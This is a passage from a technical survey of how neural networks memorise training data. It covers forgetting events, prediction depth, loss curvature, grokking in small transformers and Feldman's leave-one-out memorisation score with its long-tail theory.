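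Checking every example after every update would take too long, so each image was checked only when it came up in a batch. This misses some forgetting events, which makes the count a lower bound. An image with the record wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, right, right has two forgetting events, one for each change from right to wrong. An image is "unforgettable" if the network learns it at some point and never gets it wrong again.

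Toneva and colleagues found that the same 91.7% of MNIST digits were unforgettable in all five of their training runs, compared with only 31.3% of CIFAR-10 images. The number of forgetting events for each example was similar across runs, with an average correlation of 0.89. When they replaced the real updates with shuffled ones of similar size, no example had more than two forgetting events, so chance explains few of the high counts.

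They read a high count of forgetting events as a sign that an example has little in common with others in its class, so that training on the others undoes what the network learned about it. To test this, they randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels. None of the mislabelled images was unforgettable, and the most forgotten images were mislabelled ones. The same images had far fewer forgetting events with their original labels.

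Toneva and colleagues got better evidence about storage from another experiment. They took 5,000 images that a network had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once, and trained a new network on the two groups in turn, for 20 epochs at a time. Training only on the forgettable images lowered the network's accuracy on the unforgettable ones very little, while training only on the unforgettable images lowered its accuracy on the forgettable ones much more. What the network learns from the forgettable images is evidently enough to classify most of the unforgettable ones without storing their labels. They could also remove the 30% of CIFAR-10 images with the fewest forgetting events without noticeably lowering test accuracy, while removing images at random lowered it quickly.

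A forgetting event alone does not show that the network has memorised an image. More than two thirds of the CIFAR-10 images had a forgetting event in at least one of the five runs, but the network's test error was only 3.99%, so it would presumably have got most of those images right without training on them. Removing a block of 5,000 images generally reduced test accuracy more if the network had forgotten those images more often. The trend reversed for the most forgotten block, probably because it contained mislabelled and otherwise misleading images. A high count alone does not distinguish these from rare images that teach the network something useful.

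### Prediction depth and the state of the finished network

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, score examples by how far into the finished network one has to go before its answer is settled. They calculate this prediction depth in three steps:

1. Record the network's internal outputs for all training images at the input and after successive layers.
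2. At each of these layers, classify the image by a vote among the 30 training images with the most similar outputs.
3. Find the earliest layer from which this vote and all later votes agree with the network's final answer.

Suppose the votes for an image, starting at the input (layer 0), are airplane, bird, airplane, bird, bird, and the network's answer is bird. The prediction depth is 3, because layer 3 is the first layer from which every vote matches the network's answer.

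Images with a high prediction depth tended to look confusing or mislabelled, and the network usually settled on their class later in training. Baldock and colleagues also randomised 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels and followed the votes through VGG16. For mislabelled images, the votes in earlier layers tended to favour the original class, and only later layers switched to the assigned label. During training, the network had also predicted the original class before the assigned label, in line with Arpit and colleagues' finding that networks fit wrong labels late.

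This suggests that the later layers do the memorising, as in the experiments on benign memorisation. But the survey *SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023) describes later work that traced memorisation to particular neurons scattered over many layers. Prediction depth also depends on the training method. When Baldock and colleagues used a loss that doesn't reward confident answers, the network grouped its training images by class only in its last layers. Prediction depth therefore ranks images within one network, but no particular depth marks where memorisation begins.

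Another definition measures distances between internal outputs. Towards the end of training, a network may give nearly the same internal output to all examples of a class, which researchers call neural collapse. Wei and colleagues describe a definition by Nguyen and colleagues (2023) for datasets in which some labels are known to be wrong:

$$\text{mem} = \sum_{k} \sum_{i \in I_k} \lVert h_i - h_*^k \rVert.$$

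Here $I_k$ is the set of mislabelled training images that belong to class $k$, $h_i$ is the network's internal output for image $i$, and $h_*^k$ is the average output for test images of that class. If the network ignores the wrong label on a photograph of a cat, its output for that photograph stays close to its outputs for other cats, and the photograph adds almost nothing to the sum. To fit the wrong label, the network has to move that output away from the others. The definition is clear, but it only works for known labelling errors, so it gives no value for the correctly labelled images that make up most of a normal dataset.

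### Loss curvature around an example

If a network has learned the label of one odd image separately, its output may change sharply close to that image. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measure this through the loss. Let $H_t(x)$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels of image $x$ after epoch $t$. Their score is proportional to

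$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \operatorname{Tr}\big(H_t(x)^2\big),$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{Tr}$, is the sum of the squared curvatures in all directions.

The matrix is too large to calculate for a normal image, so the method estimates the trace. It randomly raises or lowers each pixel's value by a tiny amount, measures how much the gradient of the loss changes, and squares the size of that change. The average over ten such random patterns is proportional to the trace, apart from estimation error. The method needs only one training run.

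Garg and colleagues tested the score by changing some labels, training a network and ranking the images by curvature. The table gives the probability, in per cent, that a randomly chosen mislabelled image has a higher score than a randomly chosen image with its original label. Guessing would give 50%. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Share of labels changed | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
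|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100.0 | 97.4 | 90.9 |
| 4% | 99.9 | 95.5 | 88.3 |
| 10% | 99.9 | 92.9 | 84.3 |

Curvature detects wrong labels well, but Confident Learning, an existing method for finding labelling errors, did slightly better on the two CIFAR datasets when 10% of labels were changed.

They also compared curvature with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much training on an example raises the chance of a correct answer on it. Feldman and Zhang had estimated these scores by training thousands of networks. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet, where 1 means that the scores are proportional. These figures are weaker evidence of a relationship than correlations of the same size would be, because unrelated lists of positive numbers can also have a high cosine similarity. For two unrelated lists spread evenly between 0 and 1,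 it is 0.75. Curvature scores are mostly small with a few large values, which lowers that baseline, so there is probably a real relationship, but a correlation would have shown its strength much better.

The two measures disagreed about some images. After training without weight decay, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature belonged to pairs of duplicates with different labels, which the leave-one-out scores had not picked out. Garg and colleagues believe that the network memorised these images and that the leave-one-out scores missed them, partly because the networks used to compute those scores had not fully fitted their training data. However, if the two copies are identical, the network can fit at most one of their labels, and the high curvature may only reflect the conflict between the labels.

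Averaging over epochs matters because curvature around training images rises at first and then falls. It falls because the network grows more confident. With two classes, if one pixel changes the lead of the correct class at a constant rate $s$, the second derivative of the loss is $s^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class. This derivative is $0.25s^2$ at $p = 0.5$ and about $0.01s^2$ at $p = 0.99$. A network that has fitted all its training data with high confidence can therefore have low curvature even around images it has memorised. When Garg and colleagues used the curvature from a single epoch, its match with leave-one-out scores got worse late in training.

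The score may not work for other kinds of model. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that average curvature is a good indicator of whether a diffusion model has memorised any training images, but that the curvature around a single image was a poor predictor of how often the model produced copies of it.

### Why a hard example need not be a memorised one

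All three scores measure some kind of difficulty. Usynin and colleagues point out that none of them estimates an example's influence on its own prediction, although difficult examples are often memorised. A wrong label makes an example both difficult and influential, but a badly taken photograph may be difficult without being influential. The network might never fit the photograph, or it might slowly learn a complicated pattern that covers many other images too, in which case it would have got the photograph right even without training on it.

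Baldock and colleagues calculate prediction depth twice for each image, once from networks that trained on it and once from networks that did not. They trained 250 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random 90% of the data. Combinations of the two depths give four extreme types, which the table illustrates with birds from CIFAR-10.

| Depth when left out | Depth when in the training set | Type | Typical birds |
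|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Birds in flight against a blue background, which resemble airplanes |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

The ostriches show that a memorised example need not look hard during training either. Networks that had not trained on the 100 CIFAR-10 images closest to this type classified them correctly only 25% of the time. If networks that had trained on these images got nearly all of them right, as such networks normally do, most of those correct answers depended on having seen the image with its label. Yet the images had a low prediction depth in training, so using high depth as the sign of memorisation would have missed them.

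Even when these images were left out of training, a vote at the fourth layer classified 98% of them correctly, so the network had some general information about them. The 98% is less surprising because Baldock and colleagues had selected the images partly because early layers settled on the right class in training. Still, the later layers seem to have turned many correct early votes into wrong answers.

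### Grokking

Scores for single examples rely on the assumption that a network learns each example once and then keeps or loses it. But a network can also keep getting an example right while how it arrives at the answer changes. The clearest evidence of this comes from small networks that learn arithmetic.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in tables of operations such as modular addition and division. Arithmetic modulo 113, for instance, keeps only the remainder after dividing by 113, so $100 + 50$ gives 37. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, without its digits or size. It trained on some of the table's entries and was tested on the rest. They found that test accuracy could stay near chance long after the network had fitted the training entries, then climb to almost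 100%, which they called grokking.

Their best-known example is division modulo 97. Nanda, Chan and colleagues later studied addition modulo 113 with a one-layer transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023).

| | Power and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Division modulo 97 | Addition modulo 113 |
| Share of pairs in the training set | 50% | 30% |
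| Training accuracy close to 100% | Before 1,000 steps | Early, within a first phase of about 1,400 steps |
| Test accuracy close to 100% | Nearly 1,000,000 steps | About 10,000 steps |
| Weight decay | No | Yes |

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs. Every step used the whole training set, so a step was also an epoch. For thousands of epochs, the network was right on all of the training pairs and wrong on most of the others. Anyone who had stopped training then would reasonably have concluded that it had only memorised the answers.

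### The algorithm in the weights

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network adds once it has grokked. It treats numbers as positions on a circle, much like hours on a clock, and adds by rotating. For a few whole numbers $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network then does the following:

1. The first layer of weights turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$.
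2. The middle of the network combines these into $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, using identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$.
3. The output weights give each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are constants. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer, because $a+b-c$ is then a multiple of 113.

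The network they studied most closely used the five values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 for $k$. A single wave would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. With $k = 14$ alone, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because $14 \times 8$ is only one short of 113. The other waves widen the gap. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 only about 1.4.

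The formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's output scores, but a good fit can be misleading, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened in the network. When they removed the directions in its internal outputs that carry the five waves, it did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. When they removed everything in its output scores except the five waves, its loss fell by 70%. This is strong evidence that the waves produce the answers. The algorithm doesn't need a record of individual pairs, since it works the same way for pairs the network has never trained on.

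### How the algorithm grows while training error stays at zero

Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues looked for it in earlier versions of the network using two measures. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five waves remain in its output, which shows how well the general algorithm works by itself. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only those waves. A lookup table should hardly depend on five particular waves, so this loss stays low while the network relies on stored answers and rises as it shifts to the algorithm.

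The measures divide the run into three phases:

- Memorisation, up to about epoch 1,400. The training loss and the excluded loss both fall, and the restricted loss stays high. The network fits the training pairs without the five waves.
- Circuit formation, from about epoch 1,400 to 9,400. The training and test losses hardly change, but the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall. The network is gradually replacing one way of getting the training pairs right with another. (A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation.)
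- Cleanup, from about epoch 9,400 to 14,000. The total squared weight drops sharply as the network loses its stored answers, and the test loss suddenly falls.

So test accuracy jumps only after the general algorithm has largely formed. The remaining stored answers presumably interfere with that algorithm on new pairs until the cleanup removes them.

The network has zero training error at both epoch 2,000 and epoch 14,000, but it produces its answers by largely different mechanisms at the two epochs. At epoch 5,000 it has some of both mechanisms, so even someone who understood all of its weights could not answer yes or no when asked whether it had memorised its data.

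### Why the network switches

Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which keeps pushing the network towards smaller weights even after training error reaches zero. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) develops this into a theory. In the theory, a circuit is efficient if it strongly favours the right answers with a small total squared weight. A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it has more answers to store, whereas a general circuit does not need to change.

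Varma and colleagues predicted a critical dataset size above which a general algorithm uses less squared weight than storing every answer. They argued that this size should not depend on the strength of weight decay, although the time the switch takes may. Suppose, for illustration, that each stored answer uses one unit of squared weight and the general algorithm uses 1,000 units in total. With 500 training pairs, storing the answers uses less than the algorithm, but with 3,000 it uses more. Doubling the weight decay doubles the penalty on both, so the break-even point stays at 1,000 pairs.

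Their theory makes two further predictions. A network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on a dataset smaller than the critical size, which they call ungrokking. Close to the critical size, a network may improve late but reach only a middling test accuracy, which they call semi-grokking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, lists both as confirmed. This is good support for the theory, because an explanation made up to fit the original curves would have been unlikely to predict a reversal.

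The theory does not explain why networks memorise first. In the online discussion *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, Kaarel and Dmitry suggest that a stored answer is a very small circuit that training can find quickly. A large general circuit barely reduces the loss until part of it is in place, but then each improvement increases the benefit of the next. This would explain why the general circuit appears late and then grows rapidly.

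Researchers also disagree about how much weight decay matters. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without it or some other regulariser, but Power and colleagues' network grokked division with no weight decay. Dmitry calls it a myth that grokking requires explicit regularisation, and reports that the choice of optimiser and a fairly high learning rate made a large difference in experiments with Nina Rimsky. In most of the designs they tried, test accuracy rose sharply before training accuracy had passed 50%. Some researchers call any sharp rise in test accuracy grokking, but only a rise long after the network has fitted its training set, as in the original definition, is evidence about whether zero training error means memorisation.

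*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) explains the delay by the overall size of the weights. Plotted against that size, the training loss is shaped roughly like an L and the test loss like a U. A network that starts with very large weights can reach a training loss near zero straight away, on the flat part of the L, while its test loss is still high. It then drifts slowly towards the smaller weights at the bottom of the U. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, text and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic.

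### Whether grokking is a special case

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that grokking is an edge case with little direct relevance to practice. It normally appears with small algorithmic datasets and becomes less extreme as the dataset grows. They say that attempts to observe it in realistic settings have failed, and that on other kinds of data researchers have had to start from greatly inflated weights, which weakens the broader evidence from Liu and colleagues. Grokking may also look dramatic partly because researchers plot accuracy, since loss curves are often less striking. Jeffares and van der Schaar still consider grokking useful for testing general theories of learning, and object mainly to explanations that apply only to grokking.

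The objection is a good reason not to expect ordinary image networks to grok. Power and colleagues themselves found that training and test accuracy moved more closely together on larger datasets. But a grokked network, like the threshold rule, is still a counterexample to the claim that zero training error implies memorisation, even if its training was unusual. However, we cannot use grokking to estimate how often a network with zero training error has learned a general rule.

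A network that has memorised its data will not necessarily find a rule if it trains for longer. Power and colleagues' networks never generalised on one operation, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table in the training set. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), researchers trained a transformer with 10.6 million weights on simple arithmetic for 1.5 million steps. It was about 98% accurate on the kinds of sum it had trained on, but it never correctly answered any of 40 held-out sums involving a particular pair of digits. This test was harder than Nanda and colleagues' because the researchers withheld every example of one combination instead of a random selection. Model size may also matter, as *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) proposes.

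*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) is a more direct reply to Jeffares and van der Schaar, as it followed a large language model through its initial training. It reports no grokking across the whole dataset, where the model would first memorise most of its training data and later improve on most tests at once. It does report "local grokking" in four groups of mathematical data, where performance on related benchmark questions jumped some time after the training loss for that group had levelled off. This resembles grokking, but training loss can level off without training error reaching zero. The model also kept learning from other data in the meantime, which could have caused the later improvement.

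### From small networks to large models

Unlike these small networks, large language models often train for close to one epoch, which matters for all the measures above. Many passages appear only once or a few times, whereas Nanda and colleagues' network went through its training pairs about 10,000 times before it grokked. Counting forgetting events requires repeated presentations, and grokking requires a long period in which the network already fits its training data, so neither carries over directly.

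Timing still affects what large models memorise. *Position*, the 2026 paper calling for more research on training dynamics, describes a prediction that language models would be more likely to memorise text they see later in training. The first experiments, on the Pythia models, found no effect of order, but later studies with better methods did. However, models seem to absorb new text most readily around 10% to 20% of the way through training, although they have more unused capacity before that. One explanation is that a model needs some command of the language before it can store exact passages. Models also gradually lose text from early in training unless they see it again, which is similar to what Toneva and colleagues found in image networks.

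In some models the order of grokking is reversed, so that they generalise first and memorise with further training. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* reports an experiment in which a model trained on 10,240 photographs of faces first learned to produce new faces. It began to reproduce its training photographs much later, after roughly 100,000 training steps.

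Measures like those of Nanda and colleagues would be useful for detecting such changes, but they are hard to build for a large model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier versions of the network. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to do this for one task, and could not predict when the network would grok. For large language models, even the simpler problem of predicting which passages a model will memorise is unsolved. *Position* reports that partly trained versions of a model predict this better than smaller, fully trained models, but researchers who tried both found neither good enough.

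## Memorisation defined by leaving one example out

How difficult an example is during training is a poor guide to whether the network's correct answer depends on having stored that example. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed a definition that tests this dependence directly by comparing networks trained with the example to networks trained on the same data without it. The paper appeared at the theory conference STOC in 2020, and Feldman knew of no earlier formal definition of label memorisation.

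### The leave-one-out score

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be a training procedure and $S$ a training set of $n$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$. Let $S^{\setminus i}$ be the same set without example $i$. The leave-one-out score is

$$\operatorname{mem}(i) = p_i(S) - p_i(S^{\setminus i}),$$

where $p_i(T)$ is the probability that running $\mathcal{A}$ on a dataset $T$ produces a network that gives $x_i$ its label $y_i$. The result can vary because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. If 99% of the networks that trained on a photograph get its label right, and only 30% of the networks that trained on all the other photographs do, the score is 0.69. Feldman counts a label as memorised when its score is above some fixed value, such as 0.5.

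When a procedure always reaches zero training error, the first probability is 1 for every example, so the score is the probability that a network trained without the example gets it wrong. An ordinary photograph of a dog will score close to 0 if it is labelled "dog", because the network can learn the label from thousands of other dog photographs, and close to 1 if it is labelled "airplane". The network fits either label when the photograph is in the training set, so on this definition zero training error does not show whether it has memorised a particular label.

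### The average score equals the generalisation gap

Feldman also shows that the average score over a dataset has a simple relationship to training and test error. It takes three steps:

1. Average the first probability over all $n$ examples. This gives the expected training accuracy, or 1 minus the expected training error.
2. Average the second probability. A network that trained on $S^{\setminus i}$ has never seen example $i$, which comes from the same source as the rest, so for this network it is a fresh test example. The average is therefore 1 minus the expected test error of a network trained on $n-1$ examples.
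3. Subtract the second average from the first. The ones cancel, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{mem}(i)\right] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{test error, } n-1 \text{ examples}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{training error, } n \text{ examples}\big].$$

Adding or removing one training example hardly changes the test error of a network trained on tens of thousands, so the right-hand side is practically equal to the expected generalisation gap.

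Two networks with the same design and zero training error can differ more than sixfold in how much they have memorised. In the randomisation test, Inception reached zero training error on CIFAR-10 with both true and random labels, but its test accuracy was 85.75% with true labels and 9.78% with random labels. Using test accuracy in place of leave-one-out accuracy gives average memorisation scores of about 0.14 and 0.90 respectively.

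The averages also put bounds on how many labels can have a high score. Since no score is above 1, an average of 0.90 means that at least 80% of the random labels score 0.5 or more. With zero training error, no score is below 0, so an average of 0.14 means that at most about 28% of the true labels can reach 0.5. That average could come from a few thousand images with scores close to 1 or from all 50,000 with scores of about 0.14.

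On Feldman's definition, zero training error is neither necessary nor sufficient for memorisation. The Inception network that fitted 95.20% of the random ImageNet labels had a test accuracy of 0.11%, so its average score was about 0.95 even though its training error was above zero. The threshold rule with a cut at 0.37 has zero training error on 10,000 numbers, but its average score is on the order of one in 10,000.

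### Estimating the score for every example

The identity gives the average score with little computation, but scoring individual examples takes far more. Estimating one score to within about 0.1 requires training on the order of 100 networks without that example. Doing this for every example in a dataset of 50,000 would take about five million training runs.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a way to use every run for all the examples at once. They drew thousands of random subsets, each with 70% of the training set, and trained one network on each subset. Any given example is in about 70% of the subsets and missing from the other 30%. Its estimated score is the share of correct answers among networks that trained on it, minus the share among networks that did not:

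$$\widetilde{\operatorname{mem}}(i) = \Pr_k[h_k(x_i) = y_i \mid i \in I_k] - \Pr_k[h_k(x_i) = y_i \mid i \notin I_k],$$

where $I_k$ is the $k$-th subset and $h_k$ the network trained on it. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 have trained on a given image and about 1,200 have not. The general error bound that Feldman and Zhang prove then comes to about 0.035 for each score.

These estimates are for networks trained on 70% of the data, where each example has fewer similar ones than in the full set. The CIFAR-100 networks reached 72.3% test accuracy, compared with about 76% for the same design trained on the full set. If the networks fitted nearly all their training images in both cases, the average score would be about 0.28 on the subsets and 0.24 on the full set. How much a network memorises under this definition therefore depends on the size of its training set.

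Feldman and Zhang also measured how much each training image helps with each test image. They calculated the influence of training image $i$ on test image $j$ as the same kind of difference, using the answers on $j$. They then looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
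|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Training images with high scores | Few | 18,099 above 0.25 (36%) | About 32% at 0.3 or more |
| Pairs with high influence | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 (0.33%) | 888 (8.88%) | 1,462 (2.92%) |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

The images with scores close to 0 mostly looked typical of their class, while those with scores close to 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. On CIFAR-100, largely the same images had high scores across networks of different designs, especially when the networks had similar accuracy.

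### What happens without the memorised examples

Removing memorised examples can lower test accuracy, which suggests that their labels are useful. When Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% of ImageNet images with memorisation scores of at least 0.3 and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when they removed a random 32%. They suggest that most randomly chosen images are easy and add little to what the network learns from the others.

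The difference is fairly small, and the experiment can't separate the label's effect from that of the rest of the example. A network that never trains on an unusual photograph misses everything it could have learned from that photograph, including features that help with other classes. The result shows that examples with high scores are useful, but it doesn't quite show that memorising their labels is useful.

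The pairs are better evidence. Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000, and test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. So these training images helped with a small number of particular test images and made almost no difference to the rest.

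Some of this benefit comes from how the datasets were put together. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates across its training and test sets. But more than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of those showed similar-looking objects in unrelated photographs.

The pairs also show that a network can generalise from an example with a high leave-one-out score. If a network needs one particular training photograph to recognise an unusual kind of bicycle, and then recognises another bicycle of that kind, it has generalised from a single example. The training photograph's label still counts as memorised, because the network could not have learned it from any other photograph.

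### Why rare examples may have to be memorised

The experiments tested a theory from Feldman's first paper, which explains why accurate networks memorise so much. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many distinct types. The class "bird", for instance, includes different species, seen from different angles and against different backgrounds. A few types are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. In a training set of $n$ examples, many types will appear exactly once.

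The benefit of memorising such a label depends on how common its type is. If the type makes up about $1/n$ of all data, a network that learns its label will get about $1/n$ more of future examples right. Memorising the label of a far rarer type barely improves accuracy. But one training example of each type isn't enough to determine which type is more common.

One of Feldman's constructions makes this easy to calculate. Half of all data come from $n/2$ types, each with frequency $1/n$, and the other half from $n^2/2$ types, each with frequency $1/n^2$. A type from the first group appears exactly once with probability about 0.37, so the training set has about $0.18n$ such examples. It also has about $0.5n$ examples from the second group, nearly all of which appear once. About 27% of the examples that appear once are therefore from the first group, and fitting one of these lowers the error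 by $1/n$, while fitting one of the others lowers it by almost nothing. Skipping a random example that appears once adds about $0.27/n$ to the error on average, so a learner that fits only half of its training set has an error more than 13 percentage points above the best possible.

The general theorem has the same form. If $\operatorname{opt}$ is the lowest expected error that any method could reach, and $M$ is the number of once-only training examples that a learner gets wrong, then its expected error is at least

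$$\operatorname{opt} + \tau_1\,\mathbb{E}[M], \qquad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen type. A type with frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a type, given that it appeared once. A learner that gets the only training example of a type wrong will also get future examples of that type wrong, and these make up a fraction $\tau_1$ of the data on average.

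Feldman calculates how much a learner's expected error rises if it does not fit examples that appear only once, using a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common type has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 types and $n = 50{,}000$ examples, each such example that the learner does not fit adds about $0.47/n$ to its expected error. About 17% of the examples appear only once. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses their labels is wrong 90% of the time, so its expected error is about 7 percentage points ($0.17 \times 0.9 \times 0.47$) above the best possible error of about 15%.

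The theorem is about fitting, but the definition of the score connects it to memorisation. The probability of an error on a training example equals the probability of an error when that example is left out of training, minus the example's score. If a network trained without the only example of a rare type would have to guess its label and be wrong 90% of the time, then fitting that example requires a score of 0.9.

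### What the long-tail argument assumes

The last step fails if the network can work out the rare label from other examples. A new bird species, for instance, may look enough like known birds for the network to label it a bird without training on it, so its score would be close to 0. Accurate learning therefore requires more memorisation when rare examples are harder to predict. The scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet suggest that many are quite unpredictable for current training methods, though a better method might need to memorise fewer.

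A long tail is not enough either, unless types with frequencies of about $1/n$ make up a substantial share of the data. If all the rare types are much rarer than that, ignoring them adds almost nothing to the test error, even if the training set contains many of them.

Feldman also has to assume that a network's answer on a training example carries over to other examples of the same type. Without this assumption, one could change any network's answers on only the training images without affecting its test error. Nearest-neighbour methods satisfy the assumption when each type forms a tight cluster, and Feldman proves that certain linear classifiers satisfy it in high dimensions. The assumption is only plausible for deep networks, though the pairs that Feldman and Zhang found are direct evidence for it.

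The basic theorem assumes that no labels are wrong, in which case fitting every training example is the best strategy. When labels are noisy, failing to fit an example that appears only once adds less error, in proportion to how small the gap is between the probability of its given label and that of the next most likely one. Memorising a label that might be wrong can still help if it is the best guess available. But if a mislabelled photograph resembles many correctly labelled ones, the network can learn the right label from those, and memorising the wrong one may do harm. The theory is therefore better at explaining why networks fit outliers than why they fit obvious labelling errors.

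Cheng and colleagues later proved something similar for exact fits in regression. Arpit and colleagues' experiments seem to count against the theory, because some regularisers made random labels much harder to fit with little loss of accuracy on real images. Feldman replies that nearly all those networks still fitted the true labels almost perfectly, so they could still memorise rare examples. The exceptions were networks trained with two of the regularisers, where training accuracy on true labels stayed at around 97%. For these two, a weaker fit to random labels went with lower test accuracy.

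### Who pays when a network memorises less

Differential privacy guarantees that changing one training example has little effect on the probability of any result. A strong guarantee therefore keeps every leave-one-out score low. Feldman cites privately trained networks that reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The same designs reached 99.2% and 92.8% without privacy. The theory predicts this drop in accuracy, but private training also adds randomness that can lower accuracy in other ways, and Feldman expects better techniques to close part of the gap.

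Limiting memorisation should reduce accuracy most for groups with little data. Suppose there are ten classes, the types follow a Zipf distribution, and no example may have a memorisation score above 0.5. Feldman calculates that this limit adds about 1.5 percentage points to the error for a group with 5,000 types and 50,000 examples, and about 3.5 points for a group with the same number of types but only 10,000 examples. Training on both groups together does not remove the difference. Other researchers have found that private training and model compression lower accuracy most on unusual examples and under-represented groups.

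### When memorising exceptions does harm

In Feldman's theory, memorising a rare example helps because the network has no better way to get it right. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) studies the opposite case, in which a better rule exists and memorisation keeps the network from learning it.

Their example is a classifier for cows and camels. In the training set, 90% of the cows stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand, and the background is easier to learn than the animal. Training therefore starts with the background, which gives the right answer for 90% of the images. What happens next depends on whether each image also has random details of its own:

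- Without such details, the classifier can only fit the remaining 10% by using the animal. It ends up with the right rule and classifies new images correctly on any background.
- With them, it can fit each exception by its own details. It reaches zero training loss, has no further reason to learn about the animal, and continues to judge new images by their background.

Bayat and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers in the limit of large training sets. In both cases, the classifier gets every training example right. If grass and sand are equally common behind both animals in the test set, its test accuracy is 100% in the first case and 50% in the second.

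This is hard to detect from the average leave-one-out score. A cow on sand scores close to 1 and a cow on grass close to 0, so the average is only about 0.1. The average equals the generalisation gap for new images from the same source as the training set, where 90% of the backgrounds still match, so it cannot predict what happens when the source changes. Individual scores are more useful here, because the high ones identify the images on which the classifier's rule fails.

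Bayat and colleagues turned this into a training method. They train other networks on halves of the data, test each on the examples it did not see, and use the predictions to give more weight to examples that a network would get wrong without training on them. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 95.6% but only 47.2% on the worst group. Their method raised accuracy on the worst group to 90.5%, while the average fell to 92.4%. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, accuracy on the worst group rose only from 67.9% to 74.6%. These gains fit the explanation but do not prove it, because the method changes the weight of every example, and some methods with a different rationale did about as well. Two of them did better on Waterbirds, another image set.

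### Where the score and storage come apart

A network can store an example that has a low score. Suppose a training set contains the same photograph of a dog twice, labelled "airplane" both times. If we leave out one copy, the network still learns "airplane" from the other, so each copy scores about 0. We would have to remove both copies to see that the network depended on them.

If every image in a randomly labelled copy of CIFAR-10 were duplicated along with its label, a network that fitted all the labels would have an average memorisation score of about 0, even though it would have to store 50,000 random labels. Its generalisation gap would still be about 0.9. The identity fails here because it assumes that examples are drawn independently from a source, and a copy of another training example is not a fresh test case.

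The nearest-neighbour rule shows the same problem without duplicates. When we leave out an example, the rule gives it the label of the closest remaining one, so the score is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. On the two-class version of MNIST, where nearest neighbour has a test accuracy of 97%, the average score should be about 0.03. Yet the classifier stores all 60,000 training images and their labels in full. Most of these images score 0 because Feldman's definition measures whether the classifier needed the stored label to classify the image correctly.

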